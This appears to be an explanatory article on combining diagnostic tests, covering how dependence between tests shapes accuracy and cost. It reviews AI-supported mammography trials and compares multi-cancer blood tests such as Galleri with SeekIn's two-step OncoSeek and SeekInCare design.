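Two-step programmes need separate counts of false positives for the first test and the final result. If the two tests are independent and each has 90% specificity, the final specificity is 99%. Over ten rounds, assuming that errors are also independent between rounds, about 10% of healthy people would have at least one final false positive, but about 65% would have at least one positive first test. If the second test uses the same blood sample, they may never know that the first was positive. If it requires another appointment, they have the worry of a recall, even though the final accuracy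 figures count them as true negatives when the second test is negative.

Sensitivity also doesn't depend on which cases the second test clears. In the example, the second test clears 9 of the 90 cases found by the first, leaving sensitivity at 81%. If all 9 are cancers that would never have caused harm, clearing them spares people unnecessary treatment, but if they are aggressive, the delay could be fatal. Only long follow-up, preferably in a randomised trial, can show whether the pathway improves health.

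### Cost-effectiveness models

Health economists often estimate long-term effects with a model. A decision tree multiplies the probability of each sequence of test results by its costs and health effects. A Markov model also simulates how people move between states of health over time. Both require an estimate of the whole pathway's accuracy, so an error in the assumed dependence between the two tests carries over into the estimated costs.

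For example, suppose everyone who tests positive on both 90% tests has an investigation costing 1,000 pounds. If the tests are independent, 180 people need it, which costs about 2,200 pounds per case found. If the correlation between the results is 0.5, about 630 people need it, which costs about 7,400 pounds per case found.

Shinkins and colleagues reviewed 22 assessments, 16 of which modelled combinations of tests. Most of these 16 either did not discuss dependence between the tests or assumed there was none, and only two checked how much that assumption mattered. Shinkins and colleagues recommend modelling several levels of correlation between the tests or studying the whole testing pathway. The assessments date from 2009 to 2015, so current practice may be better.

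### What reporting guidelines ask for

Under STARD, a reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should define and justify the cut-offs for a positive result and state which they chose in advance and which were exploratory, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles*. They should also report how they identified participants, for example by symptoms or earlier test results, so that readers can tell whether a second test's accuracy was measured in everyone or only in people who had tested positive on the first.

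STARD-AI, an extension of STARD for artificial intelligence, appeared in September 2025 and is listed by the EQUATOR Network (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). It keeps STARD's core principles and adds recommendations on topics such as data origin, annotation and external evaluation (*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, 2026).

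*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting studies that develop or evaluate prediction models. It asks researchers to describe the model's purpose within the care pathway, its intended users and the flow of participants through the study. Researchers must also explain how they identified any thresholds, but only if their study develops a model. A study that evaluates an existing model with a new threshold could therefore satisfy the checklist without explaining why that threshold was chosen. The checklist also has no item for the joint results of two tests.

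Guidelines do not guarantee good reporting. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit how researchers chose the threshold. The TRIPOD+AI guideline covers only what researchers report, so a badly designed study can comply fully.

### A checklist for readers

- Did the same people have both tests, and does the paper give the joint results separately for those with and without the condition?
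- Who had the reference standard, and how long did researchers follow people with negative results?
- Could the second test and the reference standard make the same mistakes?
- Did participants come from the population the programme would screen, including people with other illnesses?
- Did the researchers fix both thresholds before looking at the evaluation data?
- Does the paper compare the pathway with the first test at a stricter threshold and, where possible, with a joint model?
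- How many cases did the second test clear, and did the researchers set an acceptable loss in advance?
- How many people did not complete the second step, and does the analysis include them?

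## Mammography: software first, radiologists second

Many European breast screening programmes already combine two tests without software by having two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In Germany, if either radiologist flags a scan, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The two readers follow the OR rule, and the conference adds an AND rule, since a recall needs both a flag and the conference's agreement. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women in this programme in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Conferences discussed 11.8% of the scans and recalled 4.2% of the women, clearing nearly two-thirds of those a reader had flagged.

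Screening software gives each scan a score, which programmes can use in several ways.

| Workflow | What the score does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sets whether one or two radiologists read the scan | Neither |
| Rule-out | Makes low-scoring scans negative; radiologists read the rest | AND |
| Direct recall | Makes high-scoring scans positive, even if radiologists would clear them | OR |
| Decision referral | Settles the lowest and highest scores; radiologists settle the middle | "Believe the extreme" |
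| Second reader | Replaces one radiologist's flag | OR, then AND at the conference |
| Third reader | Adds a flag to those of two radiologists | OR, then AND at the conference |
| Safety net | Prompts a radiologist who has cleared a high-scoring scan to look again | Neither |

In triage and safety-net designs, and with tools that only reorder the queue, radiologists still read every scan and make every decision. The software can influence them, but its score alone never makes a result positive or negative. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes a queue-reordering tool that could let radiologists read the most suspicious scans while the women wait.

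In a rule-out, the whole programme can be no more sensitive than the software, as with any first test under the AND rule. At the lower threshold in the Californian data from Milch and colleagues, the programme's sensitivity would be at most 94%.

Software used as a second reader has less power, because flagging a scan only sends it to the conference. Eisemann and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women (3% to 6%). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a version that keeps both radiologists and also sends scans above a set risk score to the conference.

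### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage by randomly assigning 105,934 women to software-supported reading or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

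About 90% of the scans had a single reader, so scans were read an average of 1.1 times instead of twice, a reduction of 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the actual reduction as 44%.

| | Software-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (95% CI) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
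| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed.

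The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20. It narrowly met this requirement, so the trial showed that software-supported reading was non-inferior on interval cancers. The trial did not show a reduction, because the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the trial was small for testing non-inferiority on this outcome. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.34, and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

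The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Software-supported reading found significantly more cancers (p = 0.031), and both groups had the same specificity. The gain was consistent across ages and breast densities. It appeared for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

False positives did not fall; at 98.5% specificity, each group had roughly 790. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups, with recall rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. The PPV of a recall rose from 24.8% to 28.3% in that analysis, but only because more of the recalled women had cancer. Someone who saw only the PPV might have concluded that the software had reduced false positives.

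The workflow would lead us to expect this result. The software could not clear a scan that a radiologist considered suspicious. Using one reader instead of two for most scans should remove some false positives, but the marks on the images may have caused others.

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with software support and 262 without, a difference of 76. But the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, when they were larger. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference.

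This also affects the sensitivity figures, because each group's figure counts only the cancers diagnosed in that group, about 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. On the extreme assumption that all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the software group found about 273 of the remaining 355, a sensitivity of 77% compared with 74% in the other group. According to the position paper, the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would be better evidence, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

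Interval cancers in the software group also looked less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 43 were of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that randomised evidence of higher detection comes from one trial in one country with one AI system. A new version of that system might change the results. In Norwegian data, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers received a score of 10 from the version used in MASAI, and 93.5% did from a newer version, so after an upgrade the same rule would send different women's scans to a second reader.

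*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the false-positive rate in Denmark's programme fell from 2.39% to 1.63% with software, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. Both changes are large, but the women were not randomised, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of them.

### Removing low-risk scans

Elías-Cabot and colleagues prospectively tested a rule-out approach on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the software classified low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Radiologists read about a third of the scans, and their workload fell by 63.6%.

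Detection was 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3 with standard double reading, and the recall rate was 5.5%, up from 4.8%. Both rose by about 15%, so the PPV of a recall stayed at about 13%. Per 1,000 women, radiologists recalled seven more, of whom one had cancer and six did not.

A rule-out alone cannot produce this result, because the AND rule never adds recalls or detected cancers. The increases presumably came from how radiologists read the remaining third, where they had the software's support and knew it had rated the scan too suspicious to clear.

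With ordinary two-dimensional mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays, both rates remained stable.

An earlier simulation on tomosynthesis scans from Córdoba predicted a 72.4% reduction in workload and 16.7% fewer recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*. In the prospective study, the tomosynthesis workload fell by 65.5%, close to the prediction, but recalls did not fall. The simulation differed in that it used an older version of Transpara and automatically recalled the most suspicious scans.

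### What stored data predict

Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a rule-out on CSAW-CC, a public dataset from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden with 873 women who had cancer and 7,850 who did not. They set a commercial AI system's threshold so that it removed half of the healthy women's scans, and kept one radiologist's original decisions for the remaining scans. The results below are grouped by breast density, the percentage of the breast that is dense tissue.

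| Breast density | Sensitivity, radiologist alone | Sensitivity, with rule-out | Specificity, radiologist alone | Specificity, with rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7.5% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 88.3% | 95.4% |
| 7.5–22% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| 22–46% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| 46–100% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 89.3% | 93.6% |

Overall specificity rose from about 0.89 to 0.94, so false positives fell by nearly half. Sensitivity fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any group.

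The pattern of agreement in these data favours a rule-out, according to the correlation theorem described earlier. The correlation between the software's scores and the radiologist's decisions was 0.67 for women with cancer and 0.07 for healthy women. The radiologist had also missed almost all the cancers in the scans that the software removed, while the false positives were spread almost evenly between the scans it removed and those it kept.

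The same researchers had a less favourable result with American data from Emory University, where the software was less accurate than the radiologists (an AUC of 0.79 against an estimated 0.85). Removing half of the healthy images raised specificity from 76.8% to 88.2% but lowered sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%. The test set had only 119 images with cancer and 271 without, and the percentages are of images, not women. Even so, the loss of sensitivity shows that the Swedish result depends on the quality of the software.

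In the Swedish data, the software had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologist an estimated 0.85. When the software removed only 20% or 40% of the healthy women's scans, the software and radiologist together generally did worse than the software alone at the same specificity, though they can still improve on the radiologist alone. When the software removed 80%, the two together found more cancers than either one alone over a range of specificities.

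Moshina and colleagues made a similar prediction about workload from a retrospective analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in Norway, which Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. Sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could reduce reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

### Decision referral, in simulation and in practice

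In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used the term decision referral for letting software classify only the clearest scans and leaving the rest to a radiologist. Their software classified scans below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. They tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had not contributed to its training. Ridley lists the three results in *Radiologists and AI*.

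| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Decision referral was better than both alternatives on both measures, so the gain cannot come from a shift in threshold. The software was worse than the radiologist overall, but it was very accurate on the scans it classified with confidence (AUC 0.982). It correctly cleared 63% of the scans without a radiologist.

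The sensitivities look high partly because the data contained only cancers that screening had found. By definition, two radiologists and a conference would have scored 100%. Cancers that everyone missed were not counted, so the study could not measure how often the software would have found them. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification and read the other scans exactly as before. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

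In a more recent Dutch design, the software produces both a probability of cancer and a direct estimate of how uncertain that probability is. Two radiologists read the uncertain scans, and the software alone decides the others, according to RSNA, the radiology society. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the workload by 38% without changing recall or detection.

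In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues examined a milder version of decision referral in everyday use. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, the software's safety net showed an alert and marked the suspicious region.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The safety net led to 541 recalls, which found 204 cancers, a PPV of 38%, compared with 15% for all recalls in the study.

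The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. Some used the software's viewer for scans it had tagged as normal and their usual viewer for the rest. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so some may be overdiagnoses. The study had too little follow-up to count interval cancers.

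Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without software (11.2% to 18.6%), and detection still 16.7% higher. In the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing those scans automatically would have avoided 1,885 false positives and missed 20 cancers, or about 94 false positives avoided for each cancer missed. This is worthwhile if a missed cancer is less than 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

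### Why trials and simulations differ

The simulations all use decisions that radiologists made without the software. Mastrianni and colleagues say that a fixed threshold is an unlikely assumption, because radiologists change their thresholds when cancer becomes more or less common among the scans they read. Ruling out scans with software makes cancer more common among those that remain. In Córdoba, the software removed almost two-thirds of the scans, so if nearly all the cancers were in the remaining scans, they became almost three times as frequent there.

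In the two-curve example, suppose a radiologist with a threshold of 1.5 finds 69 of 100 cancers, with about 660 false positives. Now suppose software, whose errors are independent of the radiologist's, first removes the lower-scoring half of the healthy women and 2 of the 100 women with cancer. If the radiologist keeps the same threshold, the two together find 68 cancers, with about 330 false positives.

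But cancer is now nearly twice as common among the remaining scans. A radiologist who weighs missed cancers against false positives as before should therefore recall women on weaker evidence, at a threshold of about 1.17. The software and radiologist together then find 78 cancers, with about 600 false positives. Most of the benefit now comes from finding more cancers rather than from reducing false positives. A simulation that kept the radiologist's decisions fixed would have predicted half as many false positives.

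Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand observed a shift of this kind in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024). Three radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms without software, then read them again with it at least six weeks later. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer, but the radiologists did not know the proportion.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
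|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without software | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with software | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and subconsciously lowered their thresholds. That probably explains only part of the change. If the scores for scans with and without cancer followed normal curves of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to reach 81% sensitivity would have left specificity at about 94%, not 67%. The study radiologists also had no earlier images or patient histories, which may have made healthy scans harder to recognise. The shift should be much smaller in practice, because no screening programme would find cancer in 50% of the scans it reads.

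The second reading shows the opposite influence. The software's threshold matched the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, and seeing its results moved the study radiologists towards that operating point. In their individual readings, they then changed 168 results from positive to negative and only 6 from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes to negative, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 the woman had cancer. After the consensus discussions, the net effect was 71 fewer false positives and 23 fewer detected cancers.

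Automation bias is the tendency to follow software even when it is wrong. The radiologists in this study were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they saw calcifications. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which less experienced radiologists were more prone to automation bias.

PRAIM hints at the same effect in practice. Where radiologists used the software, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that would have had the same tag, almost twice the rate. Radiologists using the software also read tagged scans faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for scans without a tag or alert. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small, the two groups were not comparable, and some radiologists in the control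 group may have seen the tags in their worklists. But it suggests that a second reader who knows the first result is not an independent check.

The safety net limits this problem by showing its alerts only after the radiologist has made a decision. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they did not simply defer to the alerts. Follow-up should show how many of those rejections were right.

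Stored data can also make the software look worse than it is. If the software flags a scan that radiologists had cleared, the woman was not recalled, so nobody knows whether a biopsy would have found cancer. The simulation counts the flag as a false positive unless cancer appears during follow-up. In a prospective study, radiologists can investigate such flags, which is one reason detection may rise more than a simulation predicts.

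A simulation usually applies a threshold that suits its data, but a live system may need a new one within weeks, as Kelly and colleagues found in London. A downward drift in the scores of rule-out software would be harder to notice, because the software would clear more women and the cancers it missed might take years to appear.

### Results since July 2026

An American study from July 2026 again found more cancers and more recalls with a software-driven workflow. General radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 examinations and their recall rate from 9.06% to 10.4%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), or about 10 additional false positives for each additional cancer. The PPV of a recall still improved, from roughly 4.2% to 4.8%. Breast imaging specialists had no statistically significant change in detection or PPV, so the benefit of software may depend on who reads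 the scans.

The ScreenTrustMRI trial, published in *The Lancet* around the start of December, used software to choose women for an MRI scan after a negative mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women the software rated as high-risk, those who had the scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The programme as a whole follows the OR rule, because either the mammogram or the MRI can give a positive result. This workflow can find cancers that mammography misses, but it cannot remove any of mammography's false positives.

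In November, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost 10 million pounds, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will have six times as many women as MASAI, so it could estimate differences in interval cancers more precisely if follow-up is long enough to find those cancers.

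## Blood tests for many cancers: one strict test or two steps

Multi-cancer blood tests check one sample for signs of dozens of cancers. Developers have tried two ways of keeping false positives low. Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL, is a single test with a very strict threshold. The company SeekIn proposes a cheap test for everyone, followed by a more expensive one for people whose first result is positive.

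### How the tests work

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood, and in people with cancer some come from the tumour. Galleri measures methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Methylation patterns differ between tumours and healthy tissue, and between organs. A machine-learning classifier can therefore use them to detect a cancer signal and predict where in the body it comes from. Other tests use the lengths of the DNA fragments, the sequences at their ends, extra or missing stretches of chromosome, or proteins that some tumours release.

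According to *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer*, GRAIL chose methylation after comparing several kinds of DNA measurement, each at 98% specificity. The final test had 99.5% specificity and 51.5% sensitivity in a case-control study. Sensitivity rose from 16.8% for stage I cancers to 90.1% for stage IV, presumably because advanced tumours release more DNA.

Developers aim for a specificity above 99% because few of the people tested have cancer and a positive result is hard to investigate. A woman recalled after a mammogram has more images taken of her breasts, but someone with a positive multi-cancer test may need scans of several organs, an endoscopy or a biopsy. Even a normal scan does not rule out cancer.

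In the English trial of Galleri, about 1.55% of tests were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. At that rate, Galleri finds about 475 cancers per 100,000 tests, and each percentage point of specificity lost adds about 985 false positives. If its specificity were 90%, there would be about 21 false positives for each cancer found.

### Galleri in the NHS trial

The trial, called NHS-Galleri, enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 who had no suspected cancer. They gave blood up to three times, a year apart. The researchers tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. People with a positive result went to an urgent NHS cancer clinic, chosen by where the test predicted the cancer signal came from. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's accuracy.

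| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 | 197,146 |
| Positive results | 722 | 518 | 561 | 1,801 |
| Positive results with cancer | 419 | 261 | 257 | 937 |
| PPV | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% | 52.0% |
| Specificity | 99.56% | 99.60% | 99.50% | 99.55% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Sensitivity, 12 chosen cancers | 63.4% | 47.6% | 50.7% | about 55% |

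The researchers chose the 12 cancers in advance. These cancers, which include lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer, cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. Sensitivity for individual cancers ranged from 88.9% for liver and bile duct cancer to 2.5% for melanoma. Of the 2,114 missed cancers, 713 were prostate cancers and 301 were breast cancers.

In the trial, sensitivity for all cancers was much lower than the 51.5% in the case-control study, where patients already had a diagnosis. The trial also counted every cancer diagnosed within 12 months of a test, some of which may not have existed when the person gave blood.

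Sensitivity and PPV fell after the first round, but specificity barely changed. The first round finds cancers that have built up undetected over several years, whereas later rounds find mostly new ones. Results from a single round therefore overstate what an annual programme would achieve. This applies to PATHFINDER 2, a North American study of 35,878 people. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that the study's PPV was 60.3% and its sensitivity 39.3%, close to the first-round results in England.

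A negative result gives little reassurance. The chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year was 1.55% before the test and 1.08% after a negative result. The trial could not measure false reassurance, because the researchers did not tell people when their results were negative.

### Late-stage cancers

The trial's primary endpoint was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses, which testing should reduce if it finds cancers early enough. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report that 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group were diagnosed with one of the 12 cancers at a late stage. The ratio of the two rates was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.14. The researchers had projected a reduction of about 20% when they designed the trial. The interval rules out a reduction of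 more than about 8% over the period studied.

Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 14%, from 397 to 342 (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.74 to 1.00). The analysis plan allowed no further formal tests after the primary endpoint failed, so this result is only descriptive. A slightly different count, which gives each person a single stage, shows the stages of the other cancers.

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 chosen cancers | Tested group | Control group | Difference |
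|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |

The tested group had 161 more cancers at stages I to III but only 53 fewer at stage IV, so a shift from stage IV to earlier stages cannot explain all the extra early cancers. Some of the other 108 are probably cancers that the control group also has but that nobody has found yet, and others may be overdiagnosed. Sasieni and colleagues consider overdiagnosis unlikely, because in case-control studies patients with a positive blood test survived about as long as cancer patients in general, but they accept that the current data cannot settle the question.

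If the stage IV reduction is real, it took about 3,600 tests and 16 false positives to avoid each stage IV diagnosis. That could be worthwhile if those patients live longer as a result, which the trial has not yet shown. The researchers plan to analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the final visit, but the trial was not designed to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

GRAIL emphasises the later rounds. CLP reports the company's figures of 22% fewer stage IV diagnoses in the second round and 26% fewer in the third. Charles Swanton, one of the trial's lead investigators, called the reduction "clinically meaningful" on the NHS-Galleri website because the outlook is so much worse at stage IV. Later rounds are worth examining because they are closer to how a long-running programme would work. But the second round's confidence interval includes zero, running from a 43% reduction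 to a 6% increase. The third round's interval, from 5% to 43% fewer, does not include zero, but this is one of many secondary comparisons.

GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with an academic trials unit. Critics give more weight to the missed endpoint. An editorial published with the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (reported in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). Julie Gralow, chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, saw encouraging trends but also stressed the missed endpoint, according to Cancer Health.

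Even a clear reduction in late-stage cancer would not have proved that testing saves lives. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* describes research on how late-stage cancer relates to deaths in five cancers with established screening. One of the researchers doubts that the results can predict deaths for a test that finds many other cancers. GRAIL defends its use of late-stage cancer as an endpoint and says the analysis concerns screening for single cancers.

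### The FDA panel

GRAIL has sold Galleri in the United States since 2021 as a laboratory-developed test, without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An FDA advisory panel considered the company's application on 23 September 2026, the day after the trial results appeared. All ten voting members agreed that the test is safe. They voted 6 to 4 that it is effective and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's announcement in Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026).

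The panel also wanted GRAIL to remove claims of "early" detection, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). Approval would therefore not mean the FDA had found that the test prevents late-stage cancer or death. Vohnoutka's *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* reports that panel members acknowledged that key evidence is missing.

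The panel's advice does not bind the FDA, which had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. In August, GRAIL's chief executive told analysts that he expected approval in the first part of 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

### OncoSeek followed by SeekInCare

In *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues tested SeekIn's two-step design on 617 patients with cancer and 580 people without it. The first test, OncoSeek, measures seven proteins on ordinary laboratory equipment and converts them into a probability of cancer. People with a probability of 0.5 or more go on to SeekInCare, which sequences the DNA in their blood, scores four features of it and adds the protein result.

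| | Cancers found (of 617) | False positives (of 580) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoSeek alone | 308 | 52 | 49.9% | 91.0% |
| SeekInCare alone | 370 | 10 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| Both positive (two-step) | 246 | 4 | 39.9% | 99.3% |

The second step removed 48 of the 52 false positives and missed 62 of the 308 cancers that OncoSeek had found. If the two tests had erred independently, about 185 cancers and one false positive would have remained, instead of 246 and 4. The correlation between the results was about 0.4 among patients with cancer and 0.14 among people without cancer, a favourable pattern when both tests must be positive. Some correlation is inevitable because SeekInCare's score includes the OncoSeek result.

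For the same reason, SeekInCare given to everyone is effectively the joint model. Comparing the options at the same specificity requires the sensitivity of both SeekInCare and OncoSeek at 99.3% specificity, which Geng and colleagues do not report. Normal curves fitted to each test's AUC and published operating point give a rough estimate. OncoSeek with a stricter threshold would find about 20% of the cancers and SeekInCare about 52%, compared with 39.9% for the two-step design. Adding the sequencing step therefore finds many more cancers than raising OncoSeek's threshold, but the programme probably misses about 12 more cancers in every 100 than it would if it sequenced everyone's blood.

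The main advantage of the two-step design is its cost. Geng and colleagues simulated screening five million people aged 50 or over, 1.9% of whom had cancer. They lowered the sensitivity of their tests by the same proportion that Galleri's fell between its case-control study and PATHFINDER, an earlier prospective study. This gave the two-step design a sensitivity of 22.4%. They left specificity unchanged.

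| | Cancers found | False positives | Cost of tests | Cost per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoSeek alone | 26,600 | 441,450 | $400 million | $15,038 |
| SeekInCare alone | 32,015 | 83,385 | $3,750 million | $117,133 |
| Two-step | 21,280 | 34,335 | $714 million | $33,534 |
| Galleri | 27,455 | 44,145 | $4,745 million | $172,828 |

By these figures, giving SeekInCare to everyone instead of using two steps would find 10,735 more cancers, at about $283,000 for each extra one, which is much higher than the average cost per cancer found. Compared with OncoSeek alone, the second step costs about $770 for each false positive it removes. It would probably save money overall, since the simulation leaves out the cost of investigating positive results, and scans and biopsies can easily cost more than $770. But it also misses one cancer for every 77 false positives it removes. Geng and colleagues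 recommend OncoSeek alone in low-income countries, accepting more false positives because people there often see a doctor only when cancer is advanced.

The accuracy figures behind the simulation are weak. The patients with cancer were already in hospital with a diagnosis, and a case-control design tends to overstate a test's accuracy. The people without cancer came from a health-check centre or were SeekIn employees and their parents. Their average age was 48, compared with 56 for the patients, and more than half were under 50. In NHS-Galleri, the false-positive rate rose from 0.18% in people in their fifties to 0.76% in those in their seventies. If the false-positive rate of SeekIn's tests also rises with age, it is too optimistic to leave specificity unchanged for a population aged 50 or over.

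The 99.3% specificity is also based on only four false positives, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 98.2% to 99.8%. SeekIn makes both tests, and its staff carried out the study. Geng and colleagues call for a prospective study.

### The two approaches at the same prevalence

The next table applies each set of published figures to 100,000 people, of whom 1,548 have cancer, the same prevalence as in NHS-Galleri. Only the first row is based on results from an actual screening population.

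| Strategy and source of its accuracy | Cancers found | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galleri, NHS-Galleri trial | 475 | 438 | 52% |
| Galleri, case-control study | 797 | 492 | 62% |
| Two-step, case-control study | 618 | 689 | 47% |
| Two-step, reduced sensitivity | 347 | 689 | 33% |
| SeekInCare alone, case-control study | 929 | 1,674 | 36% |
| OncoSeek alone, case-control study | 772 | 8,861 | 8% |

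Galleri finds more cancers with fewer false positives than the two-step design, whether the comparison uses case-control figures for both or the more realistic figures for both. The two-step design had fewer false positives than Galleri in Geng and colleagues' simulation only because they used the 99.1% specificity that Galleri had in the first PATHFINDER study. With the 99.55% found in England, Galleri's false positives there would fall from 44,145 to about 22,000.

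This still does not establish that Galleri is the better test, because the case-control studies recruited patients in different countries, with different mixes of cancer. Stage alone does not seem to explain the difference in sensitivity. If Galleri had the same sensitivity at each stage in SeekIn's patients, it would have detected cancer in about 55% of those with a recorded stage. But sensitivity also depends heavily on the type of cancer, and either test would appear more sensitive in a group with more liver cancers and fewer prostate cancers.

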